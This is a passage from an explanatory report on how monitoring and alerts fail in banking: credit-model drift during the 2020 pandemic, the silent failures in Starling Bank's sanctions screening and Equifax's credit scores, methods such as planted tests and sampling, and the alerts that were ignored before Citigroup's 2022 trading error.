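If every band instead holds its expected 20% of borrowers but the default rate in each band doubles, 800 of 10,000 borrowers default, compared with the 400 the model predicted. PSI is zero because the band shares match expectations and the formula does not include outcomes. AUC, calculated from the bands with every outcome known, rises from 0.73 to 0.74 because the defaulters are still concentrated in the same bands. A bank that checked only PSI and AUC would conclude that its model was working well.

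The doubling is a case of concept drift, which a monitor that tracks only inputs and scores cannot rule out, in lending or in card fraud. Two banks could have identical applicants and identical scores, yet 4% of borrowers will default at one, as predicted, and 8% at the other. Without data on outcomes, any monitor must give both banks the same result, so if it raises an alert at the second, it also raises a false alarm at the first.

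Some methods estimate a model's accuracy before the outcomes arrive, but they have to replace the missing outcomes with an assumption. The simplest averages the model's own predictions, which gives 4% in the example, and assumes that those predictions are still right.

Another method reweights data on past borrowers, whose outcomes are known, to match today's mix of applicants. It assumes that each kind of borrower defaults as often as before, and that the old data contain enough borrowers of every kind. With the actual shares in the table, it predicts that the default rate will fall from 4% to 2.9%. But if the default rate in every band has doubled, the true rate is 5.75%.

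A bank can also assume the reverse, that defaulters look the same as they always did and only their number has changed. If defaults doubled, the scores would then show it, because the share of applicants in the riskiest band would rise from 20% to about 21%. This assumption fails when the cause of default comes after the application. A waiter who applied in February 2020 and lost his job in April had the same score as a waiter who kept his job. A second model that predicts the first one's errors, like PRODEM for card fraud, relies on new errors resembling past ones.

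Credit scores were misleading in March 2020. *Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025) uses daily records from an American platform that connects small businesses with online lenders. Applications more than doubled at their peak as businesses looked for emergency money, and applicants' credit quality improved by the usual measures. A monitor of average scores would have shown a safer pool of borrowers just as those businesses were losing their customers. The number of applications was the more useful warning, although it could not show how many businesses would fail.

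More current data can help a credit model detect a shock sooner. *Bank transactions embeddings help to uncover current macroeconomics* (2021) describes a model that uses clients' transactions to predict a bank's daily default rate, the share of clients more than 90 days overdue. Lost wages appear in a client's transactions before the first missed payment. But the model still learns the link between transactions and default from past data, and that link can change when a government starts paying clients' wages.

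The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) called for more continuous monitoring in place of one-off validation. More frequent checks would reveal changes in applicants sooner, but lenders would still have to wait to see which borrowers defaulted before they could measure the scores' accuracy.

### Late and missing defaults

Default usually means three missed payments within twelve months, according to du Pisanie and colleagues. In March 2020, the most recent loans with a complete record were therefore a year old, and that whole year had been calm. The data behind the model were older still. *Comment*, a reply to the statistician David Hand about credit scoring, notes that the oldest data are commonly three years old when a bank first uses a model.

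Payment holidays, periods in which a lender lets borrowers skip payments, delayed the evidence and also made it less reliable. Suppose a borrower's loan starts on 1 March 2020 and she loses her job in June. Without help, she misses the payment due on 1 July and is 90 days late by the end of September, so the bank records a default. With a six-month holiday, the first payment she can miss is due on 1 January 2021, and she is not 90 days late until April, after the twelve-month period has ended in February. The bank therefore records a good loan, and unless somebody corrects the record, the next model will be trained to predict that borrowers like her repay.

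The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for EU banks, addressed this problem for the models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements. Its *Principles on representativeness of COVID 19 impacted IRB relevant data* (2022) list several ways in which support may have lowered recorded defaults. A bank may normally have to class a borrower as defaulted if it eases the loan terms because the borrower is in financial difficulty, but general payment holidays did not have that effect. Public guarantees may have kept some businesses from failing. The EBA thought that higher default rates might follow the low ones of 2020 and 2021, and told banks not to lower their estimates until they were sure the improvement would last.

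Bholat and colleagues describe Britain's Bounce Back Loan Scheme, under which the government guaranteed 100% of each loan and lenders did not assess whether the borrower could repay. The scheme received more than 1.6 million applications between March and October 2020. These loans provide little evidence of how well a bank's score would have worked, because the score did not decide who received the money. They could also hide failures elsewhere, since a business could use the cash to keep up payments on older debts.

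In March 2020, Sudjianto, Kosoff and Bridgers (2020) warned in *American Banker* that many machine-learning models for lending had been trained on data from good years and would underestimate defaults. Default rates were low afterwards, but borrowers had extraordinary support, which makes it hard to tell whether the warning about the models was right. An alert that relied on those outcomes could have led a bank to conclude that its model was too cautious.

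### Recalibration, manual adjustment and tighter lending

Most accounts of the pandemic describe banks changing their existing credit model's output or the lending rules around it, and few describe a switch to a standby model.

Recalibration keeps the model and corrects the probabilities it produces. Xu uses a standard formula for this. It converts a predicted probability *p* into log-odds, θ = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and replaces θ with

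α + βθ.

α raises or lowers every borrower's predicted risk, and β widens or narrows the differences between borrowers. A model that needs no correction has α = 0 and β = 1. In the example with doubled defaults, setting α to 0.77 and leaving β at 1 changes the five predictions to 19.4%, 10.2%, 6.3%, 3.2% and 1.1%. These are close to the true rates of 20%, 10%, 6%, 3% and 1%, so changing α alone corrects most of the error.

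Xu recommends that a bank recalibrate a model if the overall level has moved, and send it for review if the link between scores and outcomes has weakened. In tests on American mortgages from 2016 to 2025, a monitor of the level exceeded its alarm threshold in 69 of 116 months for a model that Xu retrained every year, while the main test for a weaker link never raised an alarm. A more sensitive test found that the link had changed, in 2018 for a model that was not retrained and in 2019 for the retrained one. Early repayment depends heavily on interest rates, so defaults may behave differently. Both kinds of test also need outcomes, which arrive within a month for early repayment but much later for default.

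In April 2020, a bank had no reliable way to calculate α and had to forecast it. *A two-stage model for dealing with temporal degradation of credit scoring* (2014) describes a scorecard whose developers shifted its predictions by the expected change in the default rate. They had only a short history to work from, and the simplest adjustment, to an average default rate, fitted best. But the correction can be no better than the forecast. A bank that forecast twice as many defaults in 2020 would have been too pessimistic if wage subsidies and payment holidays kept its borrowers from defaulting.

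The models that banks use to set money aside for expected loan losses had a similar problem, although they do not approve loans and many are conventional statistical models. The trade magazine Risk.net reported in *From one extreme to another* (2021) that these models led banks to set aside too much in 2020 and then produced figures in 2021 that lenders considered too low. Banks adjusted the results by hand and changed the models. Manual adjustment lets a bank use information that no model contains, such as the date on which a wage subsidy ends. It also makes the result depend on the judgement of a few people, and an adjustment that a bank keeps after the reason for it has gone introduces an error that no monitor of the model will detect.

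Recalibration often leads to tighter lending. Suppose the bank in the example lends to any band in which it expects no more than 5% of borrowers to default. Before recalibration it accepts the four safer bands, or 80% of applicants. Afterwards it accepts two bands, or 40%. This protects the bank if the new estimates are right. If they are too high, the bank will find it hard to notice, because it no longer lends in bands 2 and 3 and so can't observe how those loans would perform.

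Upstart, an American lending marketplace, now makes such corrections routinely. It publishes an index of how much the economy is raising defaults on its loans (Upstart, 2026). On 3 November 2026 the index stood at 1.53, or 53% above the long-run average. To detect changes sooner, the company uses early missed payments, which come three to five months before a default. Its calibration to current conditions changes both interest rates and approvals. The early figures are provisional, and the company later revised the one for April 2026 from 1.46 to 1.43.

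Correcting a model quickly can also lead a lender to refuse loans for little reason. In the third quarter of 2025, after the index had risen slightly, Upstart's models reduced approvals and raised interest rates, and the share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. With more than 2 million applications, that drop meant roughly 66,000 fewer loans. Upstart (2025) told investors that the rise had since reversed and that it saw no material deterioration in borrowers' credit. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but if it is correct, the models tightened lending in response to a false alarm.

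Some online lenders stopped lending in March 2020. On the platform that Ben-David and colleagues studied, the chance that an applicant with given characteristics would receive an offer fell from 48.2% to 14.4% during that month. The typical lender kept lending at its February level and then cut its lending to almost nothing, in effect using a kill switch without a back-up model.

It is less clear whether lenders stopped because they distrusted their models. *Models behaving badly* argues that lenders relied on their existing models until they recognised that these were inadequate, though its abstract says only that the risk of miscalibration was "likely" the reason. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (2021), puts more weight on the loss of funding. Online lenders have no deposits and depend on investors, who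 withdrew. Offers fell by similar proportions for strong and weak applicants, and loan terms barely changed until the last week of the month. Lenders who mainly feared bad predictions should instead have turned away the riskier applicants first and charged the others more. The lenders with the riskiest existing loans also tended to stop lending first. This evidence favours the funding explanation, and a lender without funds would have stopped even with a perfect back-up model.

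### The older scorecard as a back-up

A bank that had replaced a traditional scorecard with a machine-learning model might have kept the scorecard as a back-up. The scorecard would have been useful if the new model had crashed, but it was much less useful in the pandemic because both models had usually been trained on data from the same calm years.

In the example with doubled defaults, a scorecard fitted to the same past loans also predicts an average default rate of about 4%, the average in those data. It may rank individual borrowers differently, but its forecast is also 400 defaults too low. Switching to it therefore gives the bank a less precise model with the same error in the average default rate. Bholat and colleagues report that both traditional and machine-learning models needed recalibrating in 2020, and in Kündig and Sigrist's results the linear models and the boosted trees got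 worse at the same time.

*Comment* points out that a complex model can lose its advantage over a simpler linear one as the population changes, and may end up performing worse. Good scorecard builders anticipate change and choose inputs that are likely to stay reliable. A scorecard based on income and years in a job might stay more accurate during a month of lockdown than a model that relies on recent spending.

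The evidence from other kinds of lending mostly points the other way, however. *PDx* (2025), a study of digital lending, found that models built from many decision trees needed frequent updates, but that logistic regression, the usual basis of a scorecard, deteriorated more. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) found that a conventional American credit score became markedly worse at ranking borrowers during the recession of 2007 to 2009. A deep-learning model remained stable, although it predicted somewhat too few defaults at the height of the recession. Using data that included the pandemic, Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein found in *Did fintech loans default more during the Covid-19 pandemic?* that a lender's AI-based rating separated risks that a traditional model did not. A bank that switched to its old scorecard in 2020 could well have become worse at ranking borrowers without correcting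 its estimate of the overall default rate.

A more useful back-up model would have been trained on data from a crisis or used different information. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) tested models that learn from the sequence of a borrower's past behaviour. The patterns they learned did not carry over to a crisis unless the developers linked them to published economic data. With that link, AUC improved by only 0.006 to 0.013 on held-out mortgages. The benefit was limited in a second episode, which payment holidays had distorted.

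Loan officers could also serve as a back-up. Ben-David and colleagues note that banks kept lending to small businesses in March 2020 while online lenders withdrew, and suggest that long relationships with borrowers helped banks to judge them. Banks also had deposits to lend, so the comparison does not show how much each advantage mattered. A loan officer can ask a restaurant owner how many months of rent she has in the bank, which training data from before 2020 would not have shown to be decisive. But an officer who handles ten applications a day could not have replaced a model that handles thousands, so a bank would have had to reserve such reviews for its largest loans and the industries under lockdown.

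## Failures that raised no alarm at Starling Bank and Equifax

Starling Bank in Britain and the credit bureau Equifax in the United States had no outside warning when their systems went wrong, unlike lenders in March 2020, who knew that conditions had changed even if their models' scores looked normal. For five and a half years, Starling checked its customers against only about 1% of the names on the UK sanctions list. Equifax sold lenders some incorrect credit scores for three weeks in 2022. Regulators blamed a misconfigured system at Starling and a coding error at Equifax, and did not report either as a machine-learning fault. But both failures occurred in the steps that supply inputs to the program that makes the decision (a list at Starling, a date at Equifax), and machine-learning applications depend on the same steps.

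### Starling's sanctions screening

British banks must not deal with people under financial sanctions, whom the Treasury names on its Consolidated List. A bank's screening program compares customers' details with the list and sends possible matches to an analyst as alerts. Like a transaction alert, a screening alert concerns the customer, not the system.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), Starling's matching had been misconfigured since 20 July 2017. The program compared customers with only 39 of the 3,088 individuals on the list, those with UK citizenship or residency. Meanwhile, the bank grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023.

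Starling's compliance and risk staff began a full review of its sanctions screening in January 2023. On 30 January they found that the program had produced no alerts about individual customers since 1 July 2022, and they traced this to the misconfiguration. The bank corrected and tested the settings by 10 February, then screened all 3.5 million active customers again within two weeks. The second screening produced about 48,000 alerts. These were only possible matches, but Starling established that at least one person under sanctions had opened an account.

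The FCA had described much the same gap almost two years earlier. In a letter of 11 March 2021, it told Starling that the bank's written policy required screening against British, European, UN and American lists, but that in practice the bank used only the records of people known to live in Britain or have links to it. Starling accepted the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person who had moved to Britain unnoticed, and gave little explanation. Staff may therefore have thought the narrow screening was a policy choice and seen no reason to look for a fault.

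Starling also had little to alert it to the failure. It had no formal method of testing the screening, either when it installed the program or later, and no regular figures on the number of alerts. The bank fully accepted the findings (Starling Bank, 2024). Its fine of nearly £29 million also covered 54,359 accounts that it had opened for high-risk customers after agreeing not to.

### A fixed date at Equifax

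Equifax collects the credit histories of most American adults and sells reports and scores to lenders. On 17 March 2022 it changed the code on a server that calculates scores, according to a *Consent Order* (2025) issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator. Some scoring models use inputs that depend on the date, such as whether a consumer has ever been 60 days late on a credit card. The new code calculated these inputs from a fixed date instead of the current one. The CFPB called the new code "test code" introduced into a live system.

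An invented example shows why the results looked normal. Suppose the fixed date was 1 March 2021, and a borrower who last fell behind in March 2020 applies for a loan in March 2022. Her late payment is 24 months old, but the program calculates 12 months. Her score is therefore 690 instead of 715, because more recent late payments lower a score more. Nothing looks wrong, since 12 months and 690 are both ordinary values and no field is blank.

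Equifax found in its own analysis that more than 600,000 consumers received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax (2022) had earlier put the number of shifts of 25 points or more at fewer than 300,000, which is compatible with the 139,000 figure if it includes scores that rose. Most scores did not change. Two days after that earlier statement, Equifax (2022) estimated that only a small number of consumers may have received a different credit decision, but the CFPB concluded that thousands may have been offered worse terms.

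Equifax consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings. The $15 million penalty also covers the company's handling of consumers' disputes, the subject of most of the order (CFPB, *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, 2025).

Equifax began to investigate on 22 March, five days after the change, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General (2024). It corrected the fault partly on 6 April and fully on 8 April, though its own statements give only the earlier date. The fault therefore lasted 22 days, and Equifax was investigating for 17 of them. The CFPB does not explain in its findings what prompted the investigation or why the repair took so long. Rolling back to the code Equifax was running on 16 March, if that was possible, would have ended the fault much sooner.

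Equifax notified lenders later still, in the summer of 2022, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports*. But the company's chief executive told investors in June that it had been working with customers for five or six weeks, so some lenders must have heard in late April or May. Fannie Mae buys many American mortgages, and its *Selling Notice* (2022), dated 1 June, describes the news as recent and reminds lenders to correct the data they had submitted to its underwriting software. A lender that had heard nothing by 1 June still had wrong scores in its files eight weeks after the repair.

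Consumers were also unlikely to notice the fault, because it did not alter their credit reports. A borrower who checked hers would have seen her accounts and payments listed correctly.

### Why the usual monitors stay quiet

Staff see only one of the two kinds of error that a screening program makes. If it wrongly flags a customer, an analyst reviews the case and dismisses it, but if it wrongly passes one, there is no case to review. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a white paper of August 2026, describes the same problem in systems that search past payments for signs of money laundering. In live use, a bank can usually measure only one aspect of accuracy directly, which is precision, the share of alerts that deserve investigation. The bank has to estimate recall, the share of cases deserving investigation that the system finds.

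Precision can stay the same while recall collapses. Suppose a healthy program raises 10,000 alerts a year, of which 200 are true matches. If it then checks names against only 1.3% of the list, and true and false matches are spread evenly across the list, it raises 130 alerts, of which two or three are true. Precision is still about 2% and the analysts have less work, but recall has fallen from nearly 100% to about 1%.

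A monitor such as SAMM would not have helped Starling, because the bank's program had been misconfigured since it was introduced and any baseline would have come from the faulty system.

Equifax's fault began suddenly, but an individual lender would have struggled to detect it. If 5% of scores fell by 20 points, the average would fall by one point. If scores typically differ from the average by about 100 points, the daily average for a lender with 1,000 applicants varies by about 3 points by chance, which would hide the fall. For a bureau that calculates a million scores a day, the chance variation is only 0.1 points, so a one-point fall stands out, provided the mix of applicants is stable. Equifax was therefore much better placed than its customers to raise an alert.

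Neither fault would have led to a switch to a back-up, because nobody would have known to order one. Starling's fault went unidentified for 2,020 days and then took 11 days to repair, so even a perfect back-up could have helped only during those 11 days.

A back-up that used the same restricted set of names would not have helped Starling. At Equifax, the errors extended beyond the company's own scores because it also sold the wrong inputs. Scores that other firms calculated from those inputs may also have been wrong, according to the CFPB. Equifax confirmed that some lenders had used the data to create their own scores. A lender that kept its own scorecard as a back-up for a bought score could therefore have had two models that agreed but were both wrong.

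### Planted tests and reconciled counts

The easiest way to find Starling's fault would have been to plant a test case with a known right answer. A tester adds a fictitious customer with the name and birth date of a listed person and checks whether an alert reaches the analysts. A name picked at random from the list had only a 1.3% chance of being among the 39 that the program used, so a single test would very probably have exposed the fault. A tester who picked a well-known person living in London might have seen an alert and concluded that the system worked. Testers should therefore pick names at random from the whole list and misspell some of them.

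The fictitious customer also has to follow the same route as a real one. If the tester enters the name directly into the matching program, the test doesn't check whether the bank loads the current list or whether alerts reach anyone. Starling has since agreed to test its configuration regularly and to have outsiders test its screening. The outside testers found the customer screening effective in November 2023 and the payment screening effective in March 2024.

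For a scoring system, the equivalent is a set of stored credit files with known scores. If a programmer writes today's date into the code and runs the test today, every score is right, and the fault appears only as the days pass. Programmers also often use a fixed date in tests on purpose, so that the right answers don't change overnight. Equifax's "test code" may have had that purpose, though the CFPB does not describe it in that detail. To catch this kind of fault, a planted test has to run on the live system every day, with the right scores recalculated for that day.

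A second check is reconciliation, which compares the number of items at the source with the number that the model processed. At Starling, it would have shown 3,088 names on the list and 39 processed. The second figure must count the names that the program actually checked payments against. The FCA located the fault in the matching, so the program may have loaded the full list and then ignored most of it, and a count of names loaded would have looked correct. Reconciling payments would have revealed another gap, since Starling was not screening all its international payments against the list.

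Reconciliation would not have exposed the Equifax fault, because every request received a score. The company could instead have recorded the date used in each calculation and compared it with the actual date. That check is easy to run, but someone has to think of it before the fault occurs.

A bank can also count its alerts and compare the total with the number it expects. Starling's second screening produced about one alert for every 73 customers. At that rate, a bank that adds 1,000 customers a day would expect about 14 alerts a day from new customers alone, and a day with none would occur by chance only about once in a million days. A model alert triggered by a single day without screening alerts would therefore almost never be false. Chance could not plausibly explain seven months without any. The expected number has to come from a tested system, because a bank with a fault like Starling's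 would otherwise come to expect very few alerts. Starling now plans to monitor the volume and trend of its sanctions alerts.

Planted tests work best where the right answer is certain, as it is for a name on a list. It is less certain for machine-learning models used to detect money laundering. The Dutch Banking Association notes that banks train these models on past escalations, reports to the authorities or closed accounts, and that none of these is a gold standard. A bank can feed old confirmed cases through the live system to see whether it flags them. This would reveal a broken feed or a wrong date, but not whether the model can detect a new method of laundering.

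### Reviewing cases that the model passed

To find errors that nobody thought to test for, a bank can take a random sample of the cases its model passed and have people examine them. If a share *p* of those cases is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 0.1% and *n* at 3,000, this gives 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Conversely, if reviewers find no error in 3,000 cases, the bank can be fairly confident that the true error rate is below 0.1%. The table gives the smallest sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error at other error rates, and the time needed if each review takes ten minutes.

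| Share of passed cases that are wrong | Cases to review | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 |
| 1% | 299 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4,993 |

If 5% of scores were wrong at Equifax, as assumed above, recalculating 59 of them would probably have revealed at least one error. The reviewer would have had to work from the original payment records and the current date. A reviewer who only checked whether a score of 690 looked reasonable would have approved it.

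Starling could not realistically have found its sanctioned customers by sampling. If there were ten among 3.5 million customers, the bank would have had to review about 900,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they miss one in five, the chance of finding an error among 3,000 cases with an error rate of 0.1% falls from 95% to 91%.

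The Dutch Banking Association raises similar doubts about money-laundering models. So few customers behave suspiciously that simple random sampling is often impractical for a model that generates alerts itself. The association's alternative is below-the-line sampling, in which analysts review customers who scored below the alert threshold, typically just below it. Suppose 100 of a million customers without alerts deserve investigation, and 50 of these are among the 5,000 with the highest scores. Analysts would have to review about 30,000 customers chosen at random from the full million for a 95% chance of finding at least one who deserves investigation, but only about 300 chosen at random from those 5,000.

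The bank then has to extrapolate from these borderline cases to the rest. According to the white paper, the method relies on statistical assumptions and needs further work. Samples also tend to be small because analysts are scarce. Reviews are often quicker than a full investigation and involve no contact with the customer, so their results are not strictly comparable with those of ordinary alerts.

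Below-the-line sampling checks cases that score just below the alert threshold, so it is a poor way to find a fault like Starling's. If the program never compared a customer with the right name, his score looks as harmless as everybody else's. Only a planted test, a reconciliation or a comparison with another source would distinguish him.

Starling's second screening was in effect such a comparison, but it came five years late. A bank could make one every month by downloading the official list itself and using a separate program to run a simple name search on a few thousand customers. The two programs will disagree on many borderline cases, but if the separate one finds possible matches among foreign names and the main one finds none, that would point to the fault.

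Lenders can compare scores from two bureaus in the same way. In the example where the average Equifax score fell by one point, suppose the gap between an applicant's two scores typically varies by 20 points, and the scores themselves by 100. After ten days and 10,000 applicants, the fall is five times the chance variation in the average gap, but only about equal to the chance variation in the average score. The lender pays for a second score for each applicant, or only for a sample. It would also have a usable back-up, because the other bureau's score did not pass through the faulty server.

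### Keeping rules beside models

Many banks that adopt machine learning for money-laundering checks can already compare the models' results with those of their older rules, which work independently. The Dutch Banking Association recommends mixing methods because no single one covers every risk. Rules suit simple patterns, such as a cash deposit above €10,000, while models suit schemes that show up only in combinations of behaviour. When a new type of crime appears, a bank can start with a targeted rule before it has enough examples to train a model.

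Some banks use rules to raise alerts and a model to automatically close those it rates as very unlikely to be true. Staff then check a random sample of the closed alerts. Sampling is more practical here than among all customers, because a rule has already selected the cases and true ones should be less rare. But the sample contains only cases that a rule flagged, so checking it can't uncover payments that never reached the rules.

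The white paper allows a bank to replace its rules one at a time or all at once, and does not present them as a back-up model. It does not require the old and new systems to run side by side by default. Instead, the bank should show that the new model is better overall, even if it misses some cases the old rules would have caught. After the change, the paper suggests comparing the number of reports to the authorities with the number under the previous control, and tracking precision and the population stability index of inputs and scores. The bank should investigate a breached threshold but not treat it as proof of a fault.

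The association represents banks, which save money by ending parallel runs early, but its argument is sound for average performance. A bank that required its new model to catch everything the old rules caught might never retire a bad rule. The association's argument is weaker for silent failures. A comparison with last year's reports takes months to show a decline, and fewer reports may mean less crime. If a few old rules keep running on a random sample of customers, the bank can see within days that the rules are finding cases and the model is not. The rules need a connection to the payment records that is separate from the model's feed.

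## Ignored warnings in Citigroup's 2022 trading error

Unlike Starling and Equifax, which had no alert to act on, Citigroup had hundreds on the morning of 2 May 2022. A trader in its London business meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup sold about $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and it lost $48 million. The FCA fined the business £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. Their final notices, published in May 2024, describe the morning almost minute by minute.

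The trader caused the error by typing a number into the wrong field. Machine learning played no part in it, and the algorithm that carried out the order worked as the bank expected. The warnings were transaction alerts about the order, not alerts about a model. But a model alert also depends on a busy person reading it, believing it and acting on it, and few incidents show in such detail how that can fail.

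### From $58 million to $444 billion

A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader planned to offset part of the bank's resulting risk by selling European shares. The tool the trader could have used to list the shares was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the order directly into the order system, which accepted either a sum of money or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. At the index value of 7,684.40 given in the notices, that is $445.7 billion, slightly more than the regulators' figure of $444 billion. The basket contained orders for 349 different shares.

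The trader did check the size, but only in one field, which normally multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, which looked right because the trader meant to sell $58 million of shares. Other fields on the same screen displayed the true total.

A window opened at 08:56 with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible. The trader would have had to scroll through another 39 screens to read the rest, which would have taken more than half an hour at three seconds a line. According to the PRA, 65 of the warnings were for hard blocks, which cancel an order whatever the trader does, and the other 646 were for soft blocks, which a trader can override. The window mixed the two kinds and let the trader either cancel everything or override the soft warnings. The trader overrode them without scrolling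 down.

One of those warnings should have been enough to reveal the error, because the basket exceeded a soft limit of $100 million on its total value. But the system lacked the market data to calculate that total, so the warning showed only that the figure could not be found, and it appeared at the bottom of the list. Missing price data had disabled both the trader's own check and the warning that might have made up for it. A model alert has the same weakness if the monitor takes its figures from the feed it is supposed to check.

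A second window then asked for final confirmation. It showed 291 remaining orders worth about $196 billion in total, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. The trader clicked "OK", likely because they had already checked the size and expected another routine click. The length of the first list can't explain this, because the second window was short and showed the correct total.

The table follows the basket through the bank's systems, using the FCA's figures.

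| Stage | Orders stopped | Value stopped | Orders left | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 0 | 0 | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248bn | 291 | $196bn |
| Rejections for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn | 284 | $189bn |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | 242 | $163bn | 42 | $24.6bn |

The subtraction in the last row gives $26 billion, not $24.6 billion. The $1.4 billion difference equals the value of the shares the bank had already sold, so the FCA may have left them out.

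The algorithm spread the orders over the day, which limited the damage. It sold for just under 14 minutes, at an average of about $100 million a minute. Within the first five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% from its previous close. At 09:07 the trader opened a separate risk system to check a junior colleague's entry. Instead of a $1.075 billion long position, which would gain from rising share prices, the system showed an $800 million short position that was growing. The trader found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

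### Two monitoring teams

A Citigroup desk monitored orders from the bank's own traders as the algorithms carried them out. The desk was short of staff, with one position vacant for a year, and at 08:48, eight minutes before the warnings appeared, it handed over to another desk because of scheduled leave. The covering desk normally monitored orders from outside clients and not suspensions of the bank's own orders.

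The covering desk's screen received 284 alerts within six seconds, starting at 08:56:40, each about an order worth more than $25 million. The screen also showed that all the orders came from one trader. Nobody escalated the alerts or the suspensions that followed. As the market fell, clients rang the desk to ask about it, and its staff called other trading desks and checked newswires to find the cause. They learned from a senior manager that the cause was Citigroup's own order, but by then the trader had cancelled it.

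A second team monitored the whole business for signs of disorderly markets. Its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team saw eight. It emailed the covering desk at 09:31, more than 34 minutes after the selling began and 20 minutes after it ended. The team got no reply and waited four hours before following up. Emails that nobody acted on were also part of Knight Capital's failure ten years earlier.

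The filter removed 97% of the messages, including most of the evidence of how large the problem was. A single message showing that one trader had more than 200 suspended orders would have been far more alarming than the eight alerts and quicker to read.

If the covering desk had called the trader at 08:58, and the trader had still needed three and a half minutes to find and cancel the order, the selling would have ended after about five minutes. At the average rate, the bank would have sold about $0.5 billion instead of $1.4 billion. The actual reduction might have been smaller if the algorithm sold fastest at the start, before the suspensions took effect.

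### Why people dismiss alerts

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts, which develops when most of them require no action. The trading desk showed signs of it in November 2020, 18 months before the error, when a software change wrongly applied clients' price limits to the bank's own orders. A trader on the desk received a correct warning about this in the same kind of window as in 2022, closed it and sent the orders. The trader later explained that the window appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. The loss was minor. In 2022 the window still listed all its warnings together.

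In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody checked whether traders in a neighbouring part of the share-trading business were right to override soft blocks, including those in this order system. Managers could have used a record of overrides to find the warnings that traders almost always dismissed. If traders override 99% of one kind of warning and nearly all those orders are legitimate, the limit that triggers it is too low or the warning is useless.

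Alerts about possible money laundering have a similar reputation. An opinion article in American Banker cites a survey by the Mid-Size Bank Coalition of America, in which on average 8.9% of monitoring alerts merited investigation and 2.8% remained suspicious afterwards. The article doesn't give the survey's date, the number of banks or the definition of an alert. *Testimony of Daniel H. Bley* (Bley, 2017), given to Congress on the coalition's behalf, puts the share of false alarms at over 90%, a less precise figure that is consistent with the 8.9% but does not confirm it.

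It is also unclear whether the 2.8% is a share of all alerts or only of those investigated. A larger study, the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, supports the first reading. It found that 19 American banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or about one for every 25 alerts. The ratio is rough because one report can draw on several alerts. Among the banks that kept records, a median of 4% of reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement.

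Analysts have reasons both to dismiss alerts and to pass them on. Each report takes a bank 21.41 hours, according to a survey of 15 large banks by the Bank Policy Institute (2024), which represents banks and wants lighter reporting duties. But a bank can be punished for failing to file one. Court (2026) testified to Congress on the institute's behalf that this risk leads banks to file many reports of little value. At Citigroup, by contrast, a trader could override hundreds of warnings with one click.

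*The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies of people using automated aids that were sometimes wrong. When an aid was less than about 70% reliable, people performed worse with it than without it. Reliability mattered more when they had a heavy workload, as the covering desk did that morning.

The 70% is not comparable with the 8.9% in the bank survey, because reliability also counts the cases in which an aid correctly raises no alert. Suppose a system checks 100,000 payments, misses nothing, and raises 1,000 alerts, of which 89 merit investigation. It is right about 99% of payments, but 91% of the alerts that analysts review are false, so they have little reason to consider it 99% reliable.

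The trader's reliance on a single field may be an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking for evidence against it. In Green and Chen's (2019) *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, online participants used a risk model to help predict loan defaults and defendants' behaviour before trial. They could not judge how accurate the model or their own predictions were, and did not rely on the model more when it performed better.

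Professionals did little better in an experiment on hiring and lending by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. The 1,400 participants, who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany, were as likely to follow the advice of a system that discriminated as that of a system designed to be fair. Loan officers might take more care with real customers, but a bank should not assume that a person who approves each decision will notice when the model goes wrong.

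### Warnings, second approvals and hard blocks

A bank can respond to an unusually large order with a warning that the trader can dismiss, a requirement for a second person's approval, or a hard block. All three can also slow or stop legitimate orders. The table shows a hypothetical desk that sends 200 legitimate orders a year above a $100 million limit.

| Control | What lets a mistaken order through | Delay to each legitimate order | Total delay a year |
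|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The trader clicks | 10 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Second approval | The approver also misses the mistake | 5 minutes | 17 hours |
| Hard block | Nothing, if the order exceeds the limit | 30 minutes to split the order or change the limit | 100 hours |

Counting only the hours understates the cost, because prices move while an order waits. If the market moves 0.1% during a five-minute wait, a bank trying to offset a $1 billion position gains or loses $1 million. The gains and losses should largely cancel out over many orders, but during each wait the bank carries a risk it was trying to remove.

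A hard block disrupts legitimate trading much less when its limit is higher. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The same block would have stopped the whole order in London, where the desk had none. London did have a hard limit of $2 billion on each share order in a basket, but the 349 orders averaged about $1.3 billion, so most passed. Citigroup cut that limit to $250 million three days after the incident and added the $4 billion basket limit the following week.

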